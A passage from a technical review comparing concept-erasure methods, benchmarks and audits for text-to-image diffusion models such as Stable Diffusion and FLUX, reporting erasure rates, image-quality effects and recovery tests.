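ESD works much less well here than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-x removed 16 percent of the detections, compared with 55 percent on the older model in the *RASteer* rerun. UCE left the fewest detections in total, but its images match their captions much less well. EraseAnything and its successor, EraseAnything++, preserve ordinary images best, but AdvUnlearn and SalUn left fewer detections of exposed breasts than either.

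The figures in the EraseAnything++ paper don't support the claim that it resists attacks best. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded less often against it than against the other methods, in 68.8 percent of attempts. But Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 22.9 percent of attempts against it and in only 11.0 percent against ESD-x. ReFlux succeeded in at least 85 percent of attempts against every method for which the paper gives a result, including EraseAnything++. None of these models is nearly as resistant as Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with STEREO.

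EraseAnything also did poorly when *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) used it to remove three objects at once from FLUX.1 [dev]. Across the paper's ten combinations, a target was still recognisable in an average of 21 percent of images with EraseAnything and 23 percent with ESD, an older method. Average accuracy on the objects to be kept was 55 percent with EraseAnything and 69 percent with ESD, so ESD did better overall.

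The paper's own method, which needs no training, left targets in 3 percent of images and kept 72 percent accuracy on the others. According to *FlowErase-OPD*, the method computes the difference between the velocities for the target and for an anchor concept, and corrects the velocity for the user's prompt only where that velocity points towards the target.

### SHIFT: steering the text stream

SHIFT, by Konovalova and colleagues, applies the kind of steering that CASteer does in U-Nets to a new place, the text vectors leaving each of FLUX's 19 double-stream blocks. Each block adds an update to the vectors it receives. Steering only the update would leave whatever the vectors already contained about the target, so SHIFT steers the sum.

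The directions come from prompt pairs like CASteer's, 135 for nudity and 20 for an object. SHIFT computes a separate direction $s_j$ for each token position $j$ instead of averaging over positions. During generation it replaces each text vector $x_j$ with

$$\tilde x_j=x_j-\alpha s_j,\qquad \alpha=\gamma\,g\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and rescales the result to the original length, which rules out the oversized activations seen with SAeUron.

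The strength $\alpha$ depends on three quantities. The operator sets the constant $\gamma$. The gate $g$ is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and of the target's name, with negative values set to zero and a ceiling of 0.15 on FLUX. A small linear classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the current text vectors contain the target, and the fraction has a ceiling of 20. With $\gamma=250$, $g=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, the strength is 25. If the prompt is hardly related to the target and $g$ falls to 0.01, the strength is only 2.5. SHIFT also steers CLIP's summary vector because the model receives that vector as a separate input.

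Each block needs only one steering direction for the whole generation. On FLUX.1 [schnell], steering only the first two of the four steps removed Snoopy about as well as steering all four, while steering only the last two had almost no effect. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model in which the text stream's share of influence on the result drops from 90 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the last.

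On that model, NudeNet detections fell from 612 to 105, compared with 342 for Concept Ablation, 364 for UCE, 408 for EraseAnything and 426 for ESD. Ordinary images barely changed, with FID rising from 31.63 to 31.91 and the CLIP score falling from 31.59 to 31.50. As with several older methods, detections fell only for female nudity and the less explicit categories. Detections of male breasts and genitalia rose from 10 to 12.

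SHIFT's lead is narrower on FLUX.1 [dev], where it left 152 detections and EraseAnything left 199, a figure taken from the EraseAnything paper. EraseAnything left twice as many on [schnell], although the two unedited models produce almost the same number. Distillation may hurt EraseAnything, as Konovalova and colleagues argue, or their run of it may have worked less well. SHIFT's directions computed on [schnell] also worked on [dev], leaving 156 detections.

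Konovalova and colleagues tested whether SHIFT's prompt gate is little more than a keyword filter. Using a broad list of 133 patterns, they found that only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts refer to nudity explicitly. Nudity detections fell by about 73 percent on the other prompts, compared with 90 percent on the explicit ones. SHIFT also suppressed Snoopy when the prompt called him "the Peanuts dog".

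To remove all seven I2P categories together, SHIFT adds seven directions, each with its own gate. On FLUX.1 [schnell], this reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40.6 to 14.0 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for EraseAnything. The separate gates may contribute less than they appear to, because six of the directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so adding them mostly pushes harder along one common direction. The CLIP score on COCO captions also fell by 0.84, much more than when SHIFT removed nudity alone.

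Small details were harder to remove. At the strongest setting tested, people still wore glasses in 52 percent of images, down from 93, and still smiled in 47 percent, down from 72. The rest of the picture also changed a lot.

SHIFT takes 8 to 16 minutes to prepare a concept on an A100 graphics card, compared with a reported 48 minutes for EraseAnything, and stores 243 megabytes per concept. Like CASteer, it suits hosted services. Konovalova and colleagues did not test SHIFT against optimised attacks. The gate looks like a likely target, because a prompt that CLIP places far from the concept would switch the steering off.

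### Eleven baselines on Stable Diffusion 3

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison on a newer model. They removed the same six concepts from Stable Diffusion 3 as from version 1.4, using CeFlune and eleven baselines, two of which are SLD at different strengths. The table shows the erasure rates in percent for four of the concepts, the mean rate over all six, and the CLIP score on 200 COCO captions. Two of the methods are new here. RAZOR updates selected parts of the text encoder, and ConceptPrune deletes individual weights in the feed-forward layers.

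| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Garbage truck | Mean of six | CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 52.5 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| RAZOR | 48.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 7.5 | 34.1 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 49.5 | 38.5 | 35.5 | 10.0 | 35.1 | 25.4 |
| CASteer | 98.5 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 7.0 | 56.7 | 25.5 |
| EraseAnything | 82.5 | 98.0 | 88.5 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 25.1 |
| EraseAnything++ | 91.0 | 46.5 | 95.5 | 29.0 | 62.6 | 24.5 |
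| SalUn | 80.5 | 77.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 92.8 | 25.8 |
| SLD, strongest | 73.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 24.8 |
| ESD | 85.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 95.8 | 21.4 |
| CeFlune | 91.0 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 24.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 100.0 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 15.2 |

The unedited Stable Diffusion 3 already scores 31.4 percent because Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the target in all five trial images, and Stable Diffusion 3 often responds to the same prompts differently. UCE's score of 35.1 percent is therefore only a slight improvement. Relative to the unedited model, UCE removed about 5 percent of the target's appearances, against 63 percent on version 1.4. This is consistent with Stable Diffusion 3 lacking the cross-attention layers that UCE edits in version 1.4. Zhang and colleagues had more success with UCE on FLUX, where it suppressed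 most objects but left some churches and gas pumps, so the result also depends on where one applies the formula.

CASteer nearly eliminated nudity but had no effect on garbage trucks. ESD removed all six concepts well, but its mean CLIP score was low, and the score varied widely by concept. It matched the unedited model's score after removing nudity, but scored only 14.5 after removing Van Gogh and 17.9 after removing parachutes. In those two cases, ordinary prompts no longer produced sensible pictures. ConceptPrune caused this kind of damage whichever of the six concepts it removed.

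SalUn and the strongest SLD setting, both from 2023, look surprisingly good next to methods designed for transformers. But Li and colleagues had to adapt SalUn, ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves. For EraseAnything, EraseAnything++, CASteer, RAZOR and HiRM, they used the original code, although they report that only RAZOR had been tested on Stable Diffusion 3 or came with code for it. EraseAnything was designed for FLUX, so its 61.5 percent may reflect the transfer to Stable Diffusion 3 as much as the method. Only CeFlune's developers could tune their method for this test. The attacks and the check on related painters' styles covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4, so CeFlune's lead on Stable Diffusion 3 was shown only for plain prompts and general image quality.

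Unedited base models also differ in how much explicit content they produce. In Konovalova and colleagues' I2P test, NudeNet found 267 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and more than 600 in images from each of the two FLUX versions. Training-data filtering, which the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used, could explain such a gap, but so could differences in how the models interpret the same prompts. SHIFT reduced the detections for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 267 to 29.

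### How many methods reach the newer models

Li and colleagues also list which model families each method supports, counting a family if the method's own paper tested it or its official code covers it. Of the 22 methods besides CeFlune, eight support only the Stable Diffusion 1 series, among them AdvUnlearn, STEREO, MACE, SAeUron and SalUn. Another eight support Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, which still have a U-Net. Only six support a flow-matching model: RAZOR for Stable Diffusion 3, and ESD, UCE, HiRM, EraseAnything and EraseAnything++ for FLUX. Only CeFlune supports both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

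The list leaves out several recent methods with FLUX results, including SHIFT, double projections and Differential Vector Erasure. It also omits other researchers' adaptations, such as the FLUX versions of SalUn and AdvUnlearn that Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the two methods with adversarial training that did best on Stable Diffusion 1.4, have no results on these models from their developers.

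Concepts can be easier to remove from newer architectures than from older ones. CeFlune's mean erasure rate was 96.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2 percent on FLUX, compared with 76.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6 percent on SDXL. Its rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also 96.8 percent.

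## Testing 206 concepts with direct and indirect prompts: EMMA

Wei and colleagues presented the EMMA benchmark at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It tests 206 concepts, using prompts that name each concept and prompts that only describe it. One description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". If a model edited to remove dogs still generates one from this prompt, the edit has removed little more than the model's response to the name.

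### Concepts, prompts and methods

The concepts are 79 everyday objects from COCO, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and the seven kinds of unsafe content in I2P. Wei and colleagues asked for each target in up to five ways:

- **Name:** the ordinary name, such as "cat".
- **Prefix:** the name fused with another word, such as "cutecat".
- **Variant:** a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten". Celebrities and styles have no variants.
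- **Short description:** one sentence that avoids the name.
- **Long description:** a more detailed version of that sentence.

ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. Each model generated 30 images per prompt, and a classifier suited to the domain checked the images for the target concept.

Five of EMMA's 13 metrics measure erasure, one for each of the five prompt types. Two measure retention, on random and on similar concepts. Three measure efficiency, one measures image quality (FID), and two measure gender and ethnicity bias.

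To check the descriptions, four native English speakers read 94 of them and picked the matching concept from five options. They chose correctly for 91 percent of the short descriptions and 93 percent of the long ones. The image model's task is harder because it has no list to choose from.

Wei and colleagues tested ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1. This method trains the model to ignore the words for the target concept. All five methods date from 2023 or 2024, and none uses adversarial training or activation steering.

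### Objects by name and by description

The table gives the results for objects as percentages. The first four columns show how often the classifier did not find the target, and the last two show how often it found a concept that the model should keep.

| Method | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description | Random objects kept | Similar objects kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
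| Unedited | 5.7 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 21.2 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE removed objects almost completely when the prompt named them, but its score fell to 70.5 percent with long descriptions. UCE scored lower when the prompt named the object but dropped less, so it was slightly ahead of MACE on long descriptions. Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE do best on indirect prompts for objects, but in their results ESD is behind MACE on all three kinds.

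The unedited model generated random and similar objects equally well, so the gap between the last two columns comes from the edits. MACE's retention was 91.6 percent on random objects but 79.4 percent on similar ones. Models edited to remove "bicycle", for example, had trouble generating motorbikes.

Concept Ablation hardly removed objects at all. Forget-Me-Not scored 5.8 percent by name, slightly below the 7.3 percent of its own unedited base model.

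### Allowing for what the unedited model can draw

These scores depend on how often the unedited model draws the target. It missed the object in 23.2 percent of images from long descriptions, so MACE's score of 70.5 percent overstates its effect. Chen and colleagues use the relative reduction, which corrects for this. The target appeared in 76.8 percent of the unedited model's images and 29.5 percent of MACE's, so MACE reduced the target's appearances by 62 percent.

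The next table gives the results of the same calculation for all five domains. "Drawn" is the percentage of the unedited model's images that contained the target, and the other columns give the percentage of those appearances that each method removed.

| Domain | Name: drawn | ESD | UCE | MACE | Long description: drawn | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects | 94.3 | 89 | 82 | 99 | 76.8 | 50 | 66 | 62 |
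| Celebrities | 89.7 | 96 | >99 | 97 | 7.5 | 72 | 96 | 68 |
| Styles | 67.8 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 10.9 | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 | 63 | 29 | 65 | 39.4 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Logos | 42.7 | 77 | 85 | 76 | 15.8 | 32 | 27 | 34 |

No method wins everywhere. With direct prompts, MACE did best on objects and unsafe content, UCE on celebrities and logos, and ESD on styles.

The unedited model rarely drew the right celebrity from a long description, so it scored 92.5 percent for removal without any editing. UCE's raw score of 99.7 percent was only 7.2 points higher. With so few appearances to remove, a handful of classifier errors can change the result. Concept Ablation's results show how unreliable these small numbers are. With short descriptions, the classifier found the celebrity in 9.3 percent of its images, compared with 4.0 percent of the unedited model's, though the edit can hardly have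 made the celebrities easier to recognise.

Styles and logos have a similar problem, so the evidence that descriptions bring concepts back comes mainly from objects.

Unsafe content was hardest to remove, and even with direct prompts the best method removed only 65 percent of it. The results for long descriptions are harder to interpret, because Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the descriptions "fully safe". The classifiers still flagged 39.4 percent of the unedited model's images from these prompts, and some of those may be false alarms that no erasure method could remove. The averages combine nudity with categories such as hate and illegal activity, so they don't show how well each method removed nudity alone.

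The earlier *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) supports the finding with prompts that openly describe unsafe scenes. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 targets. For the three unsafe targets, a classifier flagged 64.7 percent of the unedited model's images. The share fell to 27.2 percent with Receler, the best of seven methods, and to 60.3 percent with UCE.

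Classifiers can also become less accurate on edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled the objects in some images by hand and measured the overlap between their labels and the classifier's. For the classifier they chose, the overlap was 97 percent on the unedited model's images and 68 percent on the edited models' images. For CLIP, it fell from 97 to 51 percent. The edited models, unlike the unedited one, also received indirect prompts, which may produce more confusing pictures, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The overlap also counts every object in the image, so it doesn't show whether the erasure scores are too high or too low.

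### Damage to related concepts

EMMA uses ChatGPT to choose which concepts count as similar. EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), separates several kinds of relation, including visual resemblance (tiger and cat), somewhat similar painting styles (Cézanne and Van Gogh) and familiar word pairs (sun and moon). The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept, in percent. The last two columns come from separate tests in which the target was an artist or one half of a pair.

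| Method | Target object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

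Recognition rates fell most for similar artists, from 69.0 to 27.4 percent with AdvUnlearn and lower still with Receler. Receler suppressed ordinary synonyms best, possibly because of its adversarial training. But AdvUnlearn also uses adversarial training and did no better on synonyms than MACE.

UCE did the least damage to related concepts in EraseBench, but in EMMA it damaged similar styles more than MACE did. Recognition of similar styles fell from 68.7 percent to 30.2 percent with UCE and to 58.1 percent with MACE. One reason could be that UCE replaced each artist with "art style" in EMMA but with an empty prompt in EraseBench.

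Image quality can also fall without a similar drop in recognition rates. *EraseBench* (2025), the first version of Amara and colleagues' paper, reports a study in which 11 people from the researchers' own institution compared UCE's images of retained concepts with the original model's. They preferred the original's quality in 74.2 percent of judgments, although CLIP recognised similar objects almost as often after UCE as before.

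Protecting related concepts can improve images of them but weaken the removal. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and protected animals such as tigers and panthers, those animals looked better, but cats gradually came back. Closed-form edits face the same conflict. Removing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, raising the average score for freedom from visible artifacts from 71.9 to 78.3. Removing unrelated concepts together gave 71.4.

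Removing a concept can also damage others that share only its colour or shape. For each target, Moon and colleagues tested the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP's embedding space. Bananas appeared in eight of ten images before the removal of Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, but in only two of ten after removal with ESD and one of ten with Receler. MACE still produced bananas in four, but they were the wrong colour in the example Moon and colleagues show. Ten images per word is a very small sample, but the pattern held across all 33 targets. On average, the closest words appeared correctly in 59 percent of the unedited model's images, 54 percent of UCE's and 26 percent of ESD's.

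### Categories, translations and attributes

HUB also translated its prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. With Concept Ablation, the removed celebrity appeared in 2.2 percent of images from English prompts and 12.8 percent of images from translated prompts. For the other methods, the celebrity rates stayed about the same or fell.

Naming a more specific concept in the prompt is often enough to bring back a removed one. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) introduced SEE, a benchmark that sorts 79 COCO objects into 11 categories and adds sizes, colours and materials to their names. When they removed "vehicle" and asked for cars, buses or red cars, CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of images, depending on the method, compared with 96 percent before the removal. Kitchen items were easier to suppress,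 but still appeared in at least 59 percent of images.

To remove all vehicles, an operator therefore has to list the different kinds. Saha and colleagues found that removing an object's 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one at a time suppressed the object better than removing them all at once.

SEE also measures whether adjectives attach to other objects when their noun is removed. For the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", a model edited to remove "couch" may draw a blue plant. In the unedited model's images, the second object had the wrong attribute 35 percent of the time. After editing, the rate ranged from 52 percent for UCE to 61 percent for SPM. In one example, removing "bench" shifted the model's attention for "wooden" to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

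Retention looks much worse in SEE than in EMMA. UCE preserved 67 percent of other concepts in SEE and 93 percent of random objects in EMMA. SEE's prompts are more detailed, but the unedited model still scored 92 percent on them.

### Gender and ethnicity bias

To measure bias, Wei and colleagues generated images from a neutral prompt, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and from versions with "man" and "woman" in place of "person". For ethnicity they compared "person" with "White person", "Black person" and "Asian person". The score is

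$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s(n_i,r_i)-s(n_i,a_i)\right],$$

where $n_i$ is a neutral image, $r_i$ is the matching image of a man or a White person, $a_i$ is the matching image from the other group, and $s$ is their similarity according to CLIP. If neutral images have an average similarity of 0.80 to the images of men and 0.79 to those of women, the score is 0.01, a slight bias towards men.

Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005 for gender. ESD raised this score in every domain, to between 0.007 and 0.014. UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation raised it in some domains and lowered it in others.

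In Wei and colleagues' table, ESD never raised the ethnic bias scores, although they also write that it consistently amplifies ethnic bias. ESD scored 0.024 to 0.028 for Black people and 0.015 to 0.021 for Asian people, compared with 0.031 and 0.021 for the unedited model. Concept Ablation was the only method that raised both scores in every domain, and most of its increases were below 0.01.

These differences are small and depend on the similarity measure. With SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, ESD's gender scores were almost the same as the unedited model's. Wei and colleagues argue that a small average can hide obvious changes. In their example, after ESD removed "cat", pictures of "people" riding an elephant looked much more like the pictures of men than those of women.

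Forget-Me-Not reduced bias in every domain. Its base model, version 2.1, had more ethnicity bias to begin with, which left more room for improvement. But a model would also score near zero if the words "man" and "woman" had no effect on its output, and Forget-Me-Not badly damaged unrelated concepts, so its lower scores may not mean fairer images.

### Generation time and image quality

Wei and colleagues report that edited models take two to eight times as long to generate an image. After an object was removed, generation took an average of 14.7 seconds with UCE and 19.2 with MACE, compared with 2.5 for the unedited model. The edit itself can't cause this slowdown, because UCE replaces some matrices with others of the same size.

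Their supplement confirms this, reporting that ESD, UCE and MACE all need about 35 trillion multiply-add operations per image, the same as the unedited model. Wei and colleagues attribute the extra time to the software, such as UCE's own sampling loop and ESD's switching between two U-Nets. MACE's time also ranged from 4.3 to 19.2 seconds between domains, although the computation was the same. The edited weights should run at roughly the original speed in standard software. Only Concept Ablation needed more computation, about twice as much, because it ran with more denoising steps.

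The claim that most methods preserve image quality is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on FID against COCO photographs even when the prompts ask for paintings. In the style tests, ESD's recognition rate for random retained styles fell from 67.5 to 31.3 percent, yet its FID improved from 111 to 86.

### Ranking the methods

HUB ranks seven methods on nine tasks and averages the ranks. UCE has the best average, 2.8, although it is sixth at removing the target. It ranks first on general image quality, the quality of images from target prompts, agreement with ordinary prompts, and preservation of related concepts. A method that changes little will do well on all four, so the average partly rewards weak erasure. Receler ranks first on removal, translated prompts and adversarial prompts, but last at drawing the rest of a prompt after the target is removed. A company removing a celebrity's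 face could therefore reasonably choose a different method from a hobbyist who wants good pictures.

These rankings also become outdated quickly, because each covers only the methods its developers chose to run. *eval-unlearn* (September 2026) offers a public leaderboard instead. It runs fine-tuning methods, closed-form edits and steering in one pipeline on a common base model, records the settings, and lets other researchers add methods and metrics.

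## Testing whether the concept is still in the model: SAE-Audit and related audits

EMMA and the other benchmarks evaluate only the images a model generates. If a model edited to remove dogs produces an empty street for the prompt "image of a dog", the edit counts as a success, even if the weights still contain the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this is weak evidence of removal, because a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture from a meaningless string of letters. The edited model may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped connecting the word "dog" with them.

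A stricter criterion is that the concept should be gone from the model, so that nothing can make it generate the concept. Nobody can verify this completely, so researchers give the edited model various kinds of help and see whether the concept comes back. If it does, the evidence that the concept was still in the model is weaker the more of the concept the help contained.

### Diverted guidance or lower probability

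Lu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MACE, describe two ways in which an edit might work. Bayes' rule separates them. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(x)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c).$$

$p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt, and the prompt influences the image through $p(c\mid x)$. "Guidance-based avoidance" changes that influence, so the word "dog" no longer leads to dogs, but the model can still produce pictures of them. "Destruction-based removal" lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of dogs, so a prompt for a dog produces a similar image that the model can still draw.

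ESD is an odd case. Its derivation aims for destruction, but its loss trains only the prediction for the target prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. The seven include gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target less likely, and Task Vector, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the target better and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

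The tests fall into several families:

- **Input search:** an optimiser looks for a prompt or text embedding that revives the target.
- **Visual context:** the edited model fills in a masked part of a picture of the target, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
- **Extra noise:** random disturbances during generation let the model wander further from its usual path.
- **Classifier guidance:** a small classifier steers the unfinished image towards the target. Lu and colleagues added this test in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025.
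- **Tracing:** the researchers watch what replaces the target as the edit gets stronger.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target, and in the last column the percentage for unrelated concepts.

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
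| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The methods perform similarly on plain prompts but differ on the other tests. UCE and both versions of ESD appear to steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent appears closest to destroying it. The tracing test's results are consistent with this for the methods it covers. As the edit gets stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tend to converge on one substitute for the concept, while ESD's substitutes vary.

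Other methods had mixed results. RECE held UnlearnDiffAtk to a 7.2 percent success rate but failed against learned embeddings. STEREO resisted both attacks, but when given pictures that the original model had begun, it completed the target in a fifth of them. Task Vector resisted learned embeddings but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* around a mask. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods make the model avoid the concept but leave the underlying representation in place.

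Some of the tests support this division better than others. Gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and a model that draws everything worse will recover the target less often too. This damage can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.6 and 71.2 percent, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. The column for begun pictures uses images that the original model had denoised for 10 of 50 steps, which may already contain part of the target's outline. With images denoised for only 5 steps, UCE's rate was lower, at 42.7 percent, and gradient ascent's was 1.1 percent.

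The results are least clear for the masked pictures. The classifier's input was the whole picture, including the unmasked part, and it recognised the target in 62 to 69 percent of images for every method. For the filled-in area alone, ESD-u had a slightly lower CLIP score (23.9) than gradient ascent (24.8), the reverse of what the two accounts predict.

In the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues ran the model several times and kept the image closest to the target. A later team allowed only one try and tested other concepts and a partly different set of methods. They found the target in only 4 percent of images on average.

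### Regenerating a picture without a prompt

Most edits act on the link between words and images, so another kind of audit tests the model without using words. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports an early version, which starts with a picture of the target concept and finds a latent from which the edited model reproduces it. The picture still lay in a plausible region of the edited model's distribution.

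In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the search more accurate and kept the prompt empty throughout. They tested twelve erasure methods, each on the kinds of concept it was meant to remove. For nudity, the edited models regenerated the target in 71 to 98 percent of attempts, including about 80 percent for AdvUnlearn and STEREO. For Van Gogh's style, the range was 44 to 80 percent. They took these results as proof that current methods only obscure concepts.

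Five months later, largely the same team found a flaw in that inference. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unconstrained search can make even a randomly initialised model reconstruct the target. Such a model has learned nothing, so the picture must come from the search. A successful reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an edited model has kept the concept, as with the starting-noise tests in *M-ErasureBench*.

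Their correction uses a property of ordinary diffusion. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the clean latent's variance that remains at step $t$, and the latent has $d$ numbers, its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_t\rVert^2=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d.$$

The false reconstructions passed through latents much smaller than this. TINA+ penalises such paths. Xiang and colleagues report that the penalty suppresses reconstructions from the random model but still allows TINA+ to recover concepts from edited models.

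So TINA's original percentages shouldn't be read as rates of retained knowledge. In the *VisualErase* comparison, TINA+ recovered nudity from STEREO in 47.5 percent of attempts, against 81 percent for TINA in its own paper, though the two papers also used different detectors. A random network is also an easier control to beat than a network trained on millions of pictures without the target, which might still assemble the target from edges, surfaces and shapes it has learned.

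### SAE-Audit: adding back a direction

SAE-Audit keeps the prompt the same and changes the activations. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether a fixed change inside the edited model is enough to bring the concept back. Their team includes all three of EMMA's designers.

SAE-Audit uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog on the same street. It keeps the cases in which the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model fails to draw one for the cat prompt. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model's activations then describes both models' activations with the same features, so the edit has no influence on the features.

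The audit looks for features that respond to the target in the original model and respond much less after the edit. The original model's responses on a few dozen of these features make up a direction $v$. During generation, the audit adds it to the edited model's activations $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The direction is the same for every prompt, starting noise and image position. Shi and colleagues choose the strength $\alpha$ on one set of scenes and measure the result on another. As a control, they assign the same values to randomly chosen features. They call a concept recovered if its detection rate exceeds the control's by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test.

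The audit covered six methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 11 had too few usable images. The next table gives detection rates in percent for eight of the concepts. SDErasure is another method that edits only cross-attention weights.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
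| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |
| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |

The random control stayed at 9 percent or below for these concepts, except under SDErasure for bicycles (44 percent) and Seurat (14 percent). It was zero for cats after UCE and for nudity after MACE. Across the 67 combinations, objects and nudity met the recovery criterion in 26 of 28 cases, but styles, characters and logos did so in only 14 of 39. ESD-u resisted recovery best for cats and fire hydrants, perhaps because it changes the layers outside cross-attention that help generate them, but it gave no such protection for bicycles.

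These rates are on the high side because Shi and colleagues ran every audit twice, with different rules for choosing the layers, and the table shows the better run. One rule alone recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other recovered 37, compared with 40 when success under either rule counted. They also made some design choices after seeing test results, so they call the whole comparison exploratory.

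They then rebuilt the audit for cats after UCE and fixed its settings before generating any new test images. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the direction and in none with the random control. The 15-point gain fell short of their own 20-point criterion. This test kept every prompt and seed, including those on which the original model failed, and the detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images. The direction therefore restored about a third of the original rate.

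A small pilot on FLUX.1 [schnell] found almost no effect. After double projections had removed the English springer, a dog breed, the detector found it in 11 of 48 images with the direction and 8 of 48 with the control.

### Retained or supplied?

The direction comes from the original model, so the audit itself may have added some of the concept that returns. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the original model produces $(3,1)$ for "cat" and $(1,3)$ for "dog". The difference is $v=(2,-2)$. After the edit, "cat" also produces $(1,3)$. Adding $v$ gives $(3,1)$, the original activation for "cat", so later layers that the edit didn't change will draw a cat.

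Recovery of this kind shows that part of the machinery for drawing cats still works, but not that the edited model could reach $(3,1)$ by itself. In the example, adding $v$ to the activation for "dog" also gives $(3,1)$. Shi and colleagues saw something similar when they added a cat direction from an earlier version of the audit to an ESD-x model and prompted it for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, up from 2 without the direction, and dogs in 20, down from 32. For truck prompts, it found cats in 5 of 40.

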